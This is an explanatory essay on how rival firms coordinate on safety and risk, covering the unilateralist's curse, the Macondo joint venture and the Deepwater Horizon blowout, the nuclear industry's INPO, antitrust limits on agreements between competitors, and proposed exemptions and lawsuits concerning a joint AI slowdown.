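When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, the one who acts is usually the one with the highest estimate of its value, which is probably too high. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises in their model even though every agent wants the common good and is as likely to underestimate the action's value as to overestimate it. The curse grows with the number of agents. With ten parents instead of five, the dangerous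 project in the example would go ahead 89% of the time.

An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

An agent can correct for the curse by asking what the others' inaction implies. If one of the five parents favours a project that the other four could have started and did not, the vote is in effect 1 to 4, and the odds are 64 to 1 that the project is dangerous. In the model, each agent estimates a project's value with a typical error of 1. When two agents could act, an agent should act alone only if its estimate is above 0.54. When four could, the threshold is about 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*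 argues that agents who reason this way largely escape the curse, which people often mistake for a flaw in all collective action.

Few managers will do this calculation, and a majority vote makes it unnecessary. Bostrom and colleagues found that voting among five agents did nearly as well as a decision by someone who knew the project's true value.

The curse also works in reverse when any one member can block a project, because the decision then depends on whoever has the most pessimistic estimate. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In a venture between rivals, a parent may veto a project by honest mistake or to protect a competing business, and the other parents often cannot tell which.

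Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour deferring to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disagreed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its argument on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. The paper's objection weakens as mistakes become harder for others to undo, and is weakest for a spreading species or an oil spill.

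### When the parents make the same mistake

The percentages above hold only if each parent makes its mistakes independently, but rivals often hire from the same universities, use the same contractors and rely on the same tests. Suppose each parent is still wrong 20% of the time, but half of those mistakes come from a source that misleads all five at once.

When the parents rely on the same report, a dangerous project goes ahead 50% of the time if any one parent may start it, 11% under majority voting and 10% under unanimity. Unanimity is then only slightly safer than majority voting, whereas it was about 180 times safer when the parents' mistakes were independent. It also still stops half of all safe projects if the shared report raises false alarms too. Adding voters who read the same report helps little, so parents gain more by commissioning a second, separate test.

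Parents can also make the same mistake by watching one another. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) models agents who each receive private evidence and see what the others do, but not why. They can all settle on the wrong action and stay there because no agent's private doubts outweigh the apparent agreement of the rest. A board can reduce this risk by having each parent write down its judgement before hearing the others.

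### The right to start and the right to stop

Parents vote only once on whether to start a project, but they can reconsider it at every later review. A strict rule does more damage the more often they apply it. Suppose five parents review a safe project ten times, and each has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm at each review. If any one of them can end the project, it has only a 36% chance of surviving all ten reviews.

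Temporarily pausing risky work can require fewer votes than starting it, because a mistaken pause only delays the work. If a week's delay costs $2 million and an accident would cost $500 million, a week's pause that would prevent the accident is worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.4%. The parents can therefore require several votes to start work, let any one of them pause it for a few days, and require a majority to extend the pause. The difference between starting and pausing work also matters for proposed joint pauses in AI development, where the work is already under way.

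The founding agreement can limit the number and length of pauses to keep a rival from misusing its right to pause risky work. It could also require a parent to pay for a pause that turns out to be baseless, but this would discourage honest warnings too. The right is of little use to a parent that cannot see how the work is going.

### How offshore oil ventures handle disagreement

Oil companies that compete for some fields often own others together. Their contract, a joint operating agreement, usually makes one of them the operator, which drills on behalf of them all. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2020), an operating committee supervises the operator, and each party's votes are typically proportional to its share.

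The contract for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico shows how detailed these rules can be. BP, the operator, owned 65% of the lease. The American company Anadarko owned 25%, and MOEX, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Mitsui, owned 10%. Their *Ratification and Joinder of Operating Agreement* (2009) sets out four kinds of decision.

| Kind of decision | Approval needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
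| Vote | At least two parties with 50% or more between them | Settling a legal claim for more than $500,000 |
| Election | One or more parties with 10% or more | Further spending on a well that is well over budget |
| Unanimous | Every party | Ordering equipment for a well far in advance |
| Operator's discretion | BP alone | Spending to deal with an emergency |

A vote could pass only with the support of BP and at least one partner. An election was much easier to pass. In effect, it let almost any party go ahead if the willing parties covered the whole cost. During an emergency, the parties could not use an election to opt out of its cost.

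A sole-risk clause lets willing parties proceed with work without the rest. Oil lawyers often use that name only for work that the committee has rejected, and use "non-consent" when a party opts out of work that the committee has approved. In both cases, if the parties that pay find oil, they receive a premium by keeping the absent party's share of production until they have recovered its share of the cost several times over.

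| Work that a party declined at Macondo | Amount the others could recover | Joining pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| First exploratory well | The party's entire interest in the lease | |
| Later exploratory well | 8 times its share of the cost | 1 in 8 |
| Well to measure a discovery | 6 times | 1 in 6 |
| Development well | 4 times | 1 in 4 |
| Later production system | 3 times | 1 in 3 |

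Suppose a 25% owner declines to join a later exploratory well that costs $100 million. The others pay its $25 million share and, if the well succeeds, can take $200 million from its share of the oil. If the well is dry, the owner loses nothing. If the chance of success is p, joining costs the owner $25 million and saves it an average of $200 million × p, so joining is worthwhile on average if p is above 1 in 8. The last column repeats this calculation for the other premiums, assuming a field large enough to repay them. The premium falls as the parties learn more about the field, because those who pay for the well take less risk.

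Model agreements differ on when a party may go ahead alone and what the others forfeit. Desbarats, Todesco and Royer show this for two of them in *Sole Risk Provisions in Joint Operating Agreements*. Althiyabi examined cases involving sole risk clauses and found that clearly drafted ones help prevent conflict between the parties.

Sole-risk clauses work well when the parties disagree about whether a well will make money, but poorly when they disagree about safety, because the others can still drill a well that one party thinks is dangerous. The Macondo agreement made participants in such work compensate non-participants for any resulting pollution claims. That protection depends on the participants being able to pay, and it doesn't prevent accidents.

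### Deepwater Horizon: what passive partners could see and decide

Drilling at Macondo began in October 2009, and the rig Deepwater Horizon took over in February 2010. On 20 April 2010 oil and gas rose up the well and exploded on the rig. Eleven men died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) by BOEMRE, the American offshore drilling regulator, concludes that a cement barrier at the bottom of the well failed and that the crew misread a test that should have revealed the failure.

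Anadarko and MOEX had good access to information. BP had to send them a report on every 24 hours of drilling, including any difficulties, and live data if they paid to use its system. They could inspect the rig on 48 hours' notice. BOEMRE found that both companies reviewed data on the well, but it found no evidence that either took a direct part in designing or drilling it.

The partners' main decisions concerned money. In August 2009 BP asked them to approve an estimated cost of $96.1 million. It asked for $27.9 million more in January 2010 and another $27 million in March, after the well had lost drilling fluid and the crew had struggled to control it. On 14 April, six days before the blowout, it asked for $3.5 million to line the bottom of the well with steel pipe before closing it temporarily. Both partners approved every request, and neither proposed a different plan, though the contract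 allowed them to.

A partner that became worried in March could leave the venture but could not stop the work. If it refused to pay, BP could continue without it, since an election needed only 10% support. The partner also stood to lose its whole interest, because Macondo was the first exploratory well on the lease. By then $124 million had been approved, so leaving would cost a partner with a 25% share $31 million.

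BP made the riskiest choices itself. It relied on a single cement barrier and changed the order of the closing steps several times in the last few days. On the evening of the blowout, a BP engineer in Houston questioned the result of the pressure test over the telephone but did not look at the available live data. Access to the data would therefore not have been enough for Anadarko and MOEX to catch the mistake. They would also have needed someone with the job of watching the data and the authority to stop the work.

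A passive partner may also push for more risk. The law professor David Uhlmann told gCaptain, in *Anadarko Ordered to Pay $159.5 Million for Deepwater Horizon Spill*, that Anadarko had urged BP to drill deeper when BP wanted to stop. The court did not consider this evidence. BP stopped about 1,800 feet short of its original target because its team judged that going further was unsafe.

### What the partners paid

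In May 2010 Anadarko told investors that it expected about $177.5 million from its insurers, less $15 million in deductibles, according to Claims Journal's *Anadarko Petroleum Rig Insurance Coverage About $160M* (2010). The following year it paid BP $4 billion to settle its share of the damage, more than 100 times its share of the cost of the well. MOEX paid BP more than $1 billion.

The operating agreement divided damages by ownership share unless one party had been grossly negligent, in which case that party alone was responsible. Anadarko settled with BP in 2011, so the two companies no longer had to argue over this clause. In return, BP agreed to protect Anadarko from certain claims, but not from fines. In 2014, the federal judge Carl Barbier ruled that BP had been grossly negligent.

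Barbier had already ruled in 2012 that co-owners were liable for civil penalties under the Clean Water Act, whoever was to blame. Before this disaster, the government had almost never pursued owners that did not operate the spill site, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *BP Has Settled Its Clean Water Act Penalty Claims* (2015). MOEX settled for $90 million. Anadarko fought the case, and in 2015 Barbier fined it $159.5 million. The fine was $50 per barrel spilled, or 4.5% of the maximum, according to the same firm's *Passive Owner Fined Nearly $160MM for DWH Spill* (2015).

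Anadarko argued that a heavy fine would complicate safety by making minority partners demand a larger part in drilling decisions. Barbier replied that it might instead lead them to avoid "careless operators". Uhlmann thought the fine Anadarko received was too small to deter a company worth about $30 billion. It was only 4% of the $4 billion Anadarko had already paid BP, so the earlier payment was the larger warning to other passive owners.

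### The Marine Well Containment Company

No oil company had equipment ready to stop a leak as deep as Macondo's. On 21 July 2010, six days after BP capped the well, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced that they would build a shared system. ConocoPhillips' *New Oil Spill Containment System to Protect Gulf of Mexico* describes the plan for a non-profit organisation that other companies could join. In September BP agreed to supply its equipment from the spill for use by any company operating in the US Gulf, according to ExxonMobil (2010).

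The Marine Well Containment Company had an interim system ready in February 2011. By the end of March it had ten members, including BP and Anadarko. Each had an equal share and vote, and together they had committed more than $1 billion, according to Massey (2011), the company's chief executive. The finished system includes five capping stacks, sets of valves that crews lower onto a leaking well to close it. Thirteen mostly smaller operators formed a parallel body, the Helix Well Containment Group, according to *Cooperative Containment Groups* in the Journal of Petroleum Technology.

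Rivals could agree on this quickly because the equipment does not reveal where a member hopes to find oil. They also do not have to agree on which wells are safe, because the company has no say in whether anyone drills. It can make accidents less damaging but not less likely, and the reduced damage could even lead members to take more risks, as the AI labs do in Gan's model.

### INPO and pressure among chief executives

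In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which judges how each member runs its reactors. Teams that include experienced plant operators visit every station, look for weaknesses and compare it with the best in the industry. INPO grades the station and keeps the grade and the report confidential.

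INPO cannot close a reactor. Its influence comes largely from the chief executives, who meet several times a year and must attend a session on the plant evaluations. At that session, the heads of poorly performing stations have to answer for their stations' performance, according to Claims Journal (2010). Michael Morris, who ran a utility with one nuclear station and dozens of other power plants, said that he always knew what was happening at the nuclear station but was less sure about two of his coal units. The American nuclear regulator's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls it unusual for an industry to oversee a body and also give it authority to press individual members to change.

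Financial incentives add to this pressure. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, every operator may have to contribute if one has a major accident. In the blog post *Why is INPO far more effective*, the commentator Devanney describes the operators as one another's insurers and says that a station outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Utilities also give away little by being open, because many sell electricity in separate regions. Oil companies compete for the same leases, so they would find it harder to let in a rival's inspector.

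The evidence on INPO's effect is favourable but indirect. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO was founded. A 1998 modelling study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that INPO's work led to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power. INPO's Jeff Place says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so members have a commercial reason to follow its advice.

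Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, however, so there are no non-members to compare them with. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, credits several causes for the previous 20 years' improvement, including the utilities' own safety culture and a strong regulator. Place himself gives the utilities' staff most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

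Critics object that secrecy protects poor performers, because neighbours, customers and investors cannot see which stations have bad grades. Defenders reply that staff admit more to inspectors who will not publish what they hear. Insurers and other chief executives can still punish a bad grade, which partly answers the critics, but both groups belong to the industry or depend on it.

The objection becomes stronger when the government inspects less, because the public then depends more on reviews it cannot read. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections of power plants.

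INPO also depends on its members believing that an accident anywhere would ruin them all. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a government programme to test new reactor designs had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit to a system that INPO had built around large reactors. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). Others may follow when they need insurance, because insurers consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

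## What competition law lets rivals agree on

Members of the nuclear and oil-spill bodies can cooperate without limiting what any of them sells. But rivals that agree to delay a product or leave out a costly safety feature limit competition, and competition law (antitrust law in the United States) may forbid such agreements even when the rivals mean well.

The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints.

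### Outright bans and the rule of reason

American courts treat some agreements as illegal "per se", whatever their purpose or effect. Price-fixing is the standard example. The government only has to prove that the rivals agreed, and it can criminally prosecute the managers.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the firms could have got the same benefit with less harm. Plaintiffs usually fail at the first step, so the outcome often depends on which test the court applies.

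| Agreement between rivals | Usual American test | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing prices or dividing up customers | Banned outright | Whether the firms agreed |
| Limiting output, with no joint business | Banned outright | Whether the firms agreed |
| A limit that a real joint venture needs | Judged by its effects | Whether the venture could work without it |
| Joint research | Judged by its effects | How many rival research efforts remain |
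| Exchanging information | Judged by its effects | What the information reveals and how few firms there are |

Competition law puts limits on output in the same category as price-fixing because firms that jointly sell less can charge more. Such restrictions may be lawful inside a genuine venture. Texaco and Shell put their refining and petrol sales in the western United States into a company called Equilon, which sold petrol under both brands at one price. In 2006 the Supreme Court held that this was not price-fixing, because a single business was setting the price of its own products.

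Exchanging information can harm competition even if the firms agree on nothing, since a firm that knows its rivals' next prices has less reason to undercut them. The risk is greatest when the figures are recent and detailed and the market has few sellers. For years the American agencies accepted price surveys among hospitals if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined at least five hospitals. The Justice Department withdrew this policy in 2023. Technical warnings carry much less risk, because a report that a valve sticks at low temperatures reveals nothing about prices.

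### The research-venture laws

In the early 1980s, Congress worried that fear of antitrust lawsuits was keeping American firms out of joint research. A private plaintiff that wins recovers three times its loss and can collect the whole sum from any one defendant.

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the legal risk of joint research. It required courts to judge such research by its effects. It also limited damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, if the partners notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement. The government publishes the partners' names and the venture's purpose. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. Sematech was among the ventures that used it.

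The limit on damages can determine whether a firm shares information. In the earlier accident example, sharing a safety finding saved a firm 16 on average. Suppose sharing also carries a 6% chance of losing a lawsuit over a loss of 100. With triple damages, the expected cost is 18, and the firm's lawyers will advise against sharing. With single damages, the expected cost is 6, which is less than the 16 saved, so the firm gains by sharing.

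The law does not protect exchanges of price or cost data that the venture does not need. It also excludes most agreements about what research a member may do outside the venture. AI labs could therefore gain protection for a joint safety laboratory by notifying the government of it, but not for a pact to slow their own separate research.

Informal cooperation is also hard to fit within competition law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that AI researchers who discover a shared danger need to contact one another quickly, often with no formal contract to report to regulators.

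### The withdrawn guidelines

In April 2000, the two agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under these guidelines, they would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members had no more than 20% of the market, or a research venture that left at least three comparable research efforts outside it. If five labs led an industry, a research venture between two of them could have met the second condition, but one that included all five could not.

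The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date, and told firms to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against withdrawing them just before a change of government. The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement, but had not issued any guidance on AI security by August 2026, according to Just Security. The research institute RAND was among those that asked them to cover it.

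### Joint research in the European Union

The EU's basic treaty forbids agreements that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. An agreement with a harmful object, such as price-fixing, is unlawful without proof of its effects. The firms may still try to justify it, which the American ban does not allow. They have to show that it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the gain, contains only the restrictions it needs and leaves enough competition.

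Most research partners do not have to go through this exercise, because of a regulation that took effect in 2023. It automatically exempts joint research between rivals that together hold no more than 25% of the market, provided that every partner gets full access to the final results. If the partners also sell the resulting product together, the exemption lasts for seven years from the product's first sale.

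Partners lose the exemption if they fix prices or, in most cases, limit output. They also lose it if they stop one another from doing independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field after the project ends. Under both American and European law, rivals may combine their research, but they take a serious risk if they agree not to do any.

### Two cases about cleaner cars

Suppose two carmakers each earn 100, and a cleaner exhaust system would cost each of them 10. If only one fits it, that company wins customers worth 20 from the other.

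| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fits the cleaner system | 100 | 100 |
| Only A fits it | 110 | 80 |
| Both fit it | 90 | 90 |

Each company does better by fitting the system, whatever the other does, so if they compete, both fit it. Each ends up with 90 and the public gets cleaner air. If they agree not to fit it, each gets 10 more but the public breathes dirtier air.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging an agreement that none of the carmakers would install a pollution control device before the others. The companies had also agreed in 1955 to share patents on pollution controls without charge, which looked public-spirited. The government alleged that they delayed one device outside California for a year and planned to hold back exhaust controls until the 1967 models. They fitted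 exhaust controls to the 1966 models after California approved devices from independent makers.

Free sharing of patents may itself have slowed the work, since a company that invented a better device could not use it to get ahead. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, each firm also does less research when firms share all results without a joint research budget.

The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting anything. The consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about them. It also required them to license their pooled patents to outsiders free of charge. Ralph Nader and other critics had wanted a trial, because the settlement kept most of the government's evidence from the public. The case is therefore evidence of what the government believed and what the companies would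 accept, but no court ever decided whether they had conspired.

The facts of the European case are firmer because the companies admitted their part. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss cleaning the exhaust of diesel cars. The method was to spray a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust, where it breaks down harmful nitrogen oxides. A larger tank lets a car use more AdBlue and clean its exhaust better, but takes up space and adds weight.

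Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler agreed on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and on how far a car should run before a refill. In July 2021, the European Commission found that this assured each company that the others would not clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although the technology allowed it. It fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the arrangement.

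This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limiting technical development, without any price-fixing, and it reduced the fines by 20% for that reason. The Commission did not find that the companies had conspired to cheat emissions tests, which was a separate scandal at Volkswagen. It accepted some of their cooperation, including common quality standards for AdBlue and a shared design for the filler neck. Drivers benefit if every pump fits every car, and neither agreement stopped a company from building a cleaner car.

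In both cases, the alleged agreement made a product more harmful to the public. An agreement between AI labs to delay a dangerous model would aim to reduce harm, but the labs' own payoffs could be the same as the carmakers'. If each lab gets 90 when both race to release a model and 100 when both wait, both gain by waiting, whether or not the model is dangerous. Since the members of a safety pact can profit just as those of a cartel do, a court has to consider the effects on everyone else to tell the two apart, and American law restricts how far it may do so.

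### Why safety is a weak defence

The restriction comes from *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The government called this a ban on competitive bidding. The society replied that engineers who competed on price would do shoddy, careless work that would make bridges and buildings dangerous.

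The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that the rule of reason concerns only an agreement's effect on competition, and that Congress had already decided that competition was good. Exceptions for dangerous goods and services, it said, would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". In a 2021 case about payments to college athletes, the court again refused to accept social aims as an excuse for an agreement.

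The ruling leaves some room for safety agreements. Rivals can defend a standard that makes customers more willing to buy, such as a common test for electrical plugs, because that helps competition. A limit whose benefits go to people outside the market is much harder to defend. Limits meant to reduce catastrophic risk from AI are usually of this kind, because they make the public as a whole safer while a subscriber who wants the newest model loses something.

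Courts have good reason to distrust safety claims. In 1980, a maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted its product approved in the main American electrical code. Steel companies argued that plastic was a fire hazard and recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law.

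Rivals have much more freedom when they talk to the government. Under a doctrine from a 1961 case about railways and trucking companies, they may lobby together for a law even if it would hurt their competitors. AI labs may therefore jointly ask Congress to impose a slowdown on all of them. The steel companies could not rely on this doctrine because they had packed a private association's meeting.

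### The Banks-Schiff bill

The American dispute over AI began with a practice called distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Several US labs disclosed in early 2026 that Chinese companies were doing this on a large scale. Identifying the companies responsible takes data from several labs, such as which accounts send suspicious questions. Leading labs share safety information through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from any discussion of how to counter distillation, Just Security reports.

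On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to remove this obstacle. Its companion in the U.S. House, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), went to the Judiciary Committee. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), Senator Banks's office presents the measure as a defence against Chinese espionage.

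The text goes further than that. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could share information and help one another against a list of risks:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
- help with chemical, biological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
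- AI that people can no longer properly monitor, control or shut down
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- break-ins that create one of these dangers or serve one of the four countries.

Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce these risks, if they first told the Justice Department in writing. The table compares this with the existing research laws.

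| | Research-venture laws | Banks-Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Joint research, production and standards | Sharing information on AI risks, and agreements to delay AI |
| Notice to the government | Within 90 days of signing | Before a delay; none for sharing information |
| Publication | Names and purpose | None |
| Effect | Judged by effects, with single damages | Complete defence, if the companies prove their case |

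Companies that relied on the bill would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial" part of what they did had any other purpose. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall. A Just Security article calls abuse "highly unlikely" with these safeguards. Its writers had drafted a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute and advised the bill's sponsors.

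The safeguards are weaker for delays than for information. The bill expressly rules out price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts, but only in the part on sharing information. A delay would need notice but no approval, and the companies could begin at once. Customers might never learn of it, because the department would have to keep the notice secret. A notice might describe an unsolved weakness in a model, which is a reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also removes a check that the 1984 law provides.

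Supporters tried other routes too. Representative Bob Latta, who also sponsored the House bill, had offered an earlier version in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year.

### The request for a wider exemption

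In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for labs to slow down together. He asked the government to mediate or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies could start work without waiting for an exemption or a new law.

Three days after the essay, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion, and that this was the first public sign of the administration's view. By early October, companies had approached Congress and the regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt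 to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The waiver Amodei requested would cover conversations about a danger, which are mostly lawful already. The exemption described by Law360 would cover a joint slowdown, which resembles the limits on output that courts ban outright.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they want triple damages and an order to end the alleged slowdown pact.

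Their complaint relies entirely on public statements and press reports. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other chief executives' replies as acceptance. It also cites OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to the complaint, the companies' discussion of a waiver shows that they knew the risk.

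The plaintiffs argue that private companies should not settle safety concerns among themselves, but they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not claim that the concerns are false. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI could "kill us all" if self-serving agreements between companies controlled its safety, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

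The plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement. Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required a complaint to include facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behavior by rivals. Public support for a slowdown is not in itself a promise to slow down, and the companies can argue that much of what they said was lobbying. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes joint work that had already begun. But that work may have concerned safety tests or common standards, which courts would judge by their effects.

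To win damages, the plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. This is hard when the products keep improving, because they would have to compare today's models with better ones that nobody built. But if a pact made a subscription worth $1 a month less to 10 million people for six months, their losses would total $60 million. Triple damages would be $180 million, and any one of the four companies could have to pay it all.

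The Banks-Schiff bill would have protected the companies only if they had notified the Justice Department before coordinating a slowdown, and a public essay would not have counted as notice.

### Exemption, guidance or no change

The best argument for an exemption is that nothing else binds everyone who can sue. A statement by the federal agencies does not prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law. Just Security cites cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the agencies said antitrust law was no obstacle to sharing information about computer attacks, but companies remained so unsure that Congress passed an exemption the following year.

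Some useful agreements are hard to defend without a new law. Suppose several labs want to give the government more than the 30 days a recent executive order suggests for testing a new model. Any lab that does so alone falls behind, but an agreement among them all to do it limits output.

Supporters of guidance answer that agencies can correct a mistake faster than Congress. A firm can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC issues similar opinions. Just Security objects that these often take months. But during the pandemic in 2020, the agencies promised answers within seven days on urgent health projects, so the delay partly reflects priorities. A letter also responds to one specific plan, whereas an exemption must cover plans nobody has thought of yet. However, a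 court need not follow a letter, and one would not have prevented the Buist lawsuit.

Opponents of changing the law say it already allows what is needed. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that AI labs have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Besides the research-venture laws, the Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervised. Congress or a regulator could also order a delay, and companies obeying that order would not be making an agreement with each other.

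Other opponents doubt the labs' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objects that an exemption would let dominant labs write the safety rules for everyone else. Gomez competes with those labs, but the history of the electrical code supports his worry.

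The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, consulted antitrust experts of its own choosing for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). It reports that most of them opposed a formal exemption and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought that even guidance should not invite officials to weigh safety against competition, since the 1978 engineers' case arguably forbids it. The article does not name the experts or count their answers, so it is better evidence of their arguments than of opinion in the field.

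The sides disagree partly about whether the law is what keeps the labs from cooperating. Company lawyers reportedly block many contacts, and Meserole's testimony supports this. Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already worked together for weeks without an exemption, which suggests that the law does not prevent all cooperation. But that work is now evidence against them in court, which will probably make other companies' lawyers more cautious.

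The case for a new law is therefore strongest for exchanging warnings about attacks and dangerous abilities, because such exchanges seldom harm customers and the main problem is legal uncertainty. The case is weaker for joint delays, because a lab that is behind would ask for the same delay as a lab that is worried about safety. Requiring the Justice Department to approve each delay, publish at least its length and members, and let it lapse after a fixed time would answer much of the criticism, but would slow the process somewhat.

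## What AI labs share and how their joint bodies decide

Frontier AI labs already cooperate on safety without the antitrust exemption some of them want. They exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, and in 2025 two of them tested each other's models. In September 2026, six companies signed a safety accord with the White House, and three labs are planning a body that would set common standards. Each company still decides alone whether to train or release a model, and unlike the parents of Airbus or CFM, these companies do not build or sell anything together.

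The companies involved differ from one arrangement to the next.

| Company | Belongs to the Forum | Signed the White House accord | Reported to be planning the standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | No | Yes | No |

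Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take part in all three. SpaceX's xAI competes with them directly but is outside the Forum, so it does not receive the warnings its rivals exchange there.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. A few days earlier, they and three other companies had promised the White House that they would share information about the risks of AI. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in 2024. The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members, whose representatives sit on its board. It develops common safety practices and supports research on AI safety.

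At its launch, the Forum opened membership to companies that develop frontier models, show a commitment to safety and are willing to work on joint projects. These criteria keep the group small and limit it to firms with something useful to report. They also leave out smaller developers, although the same attacks may work on their models.

The Forum handles far less money than Sematech, which spent about $200 million a year. Its best-known joint expense is the AI Safety Fund, which the founders and several philanthropists set up in October 2023 with a little over $10 million to support outside researchers. A member that left the Forum would stop receiving the other members' warnings, but it would not have to give up a factory, patents or shares.

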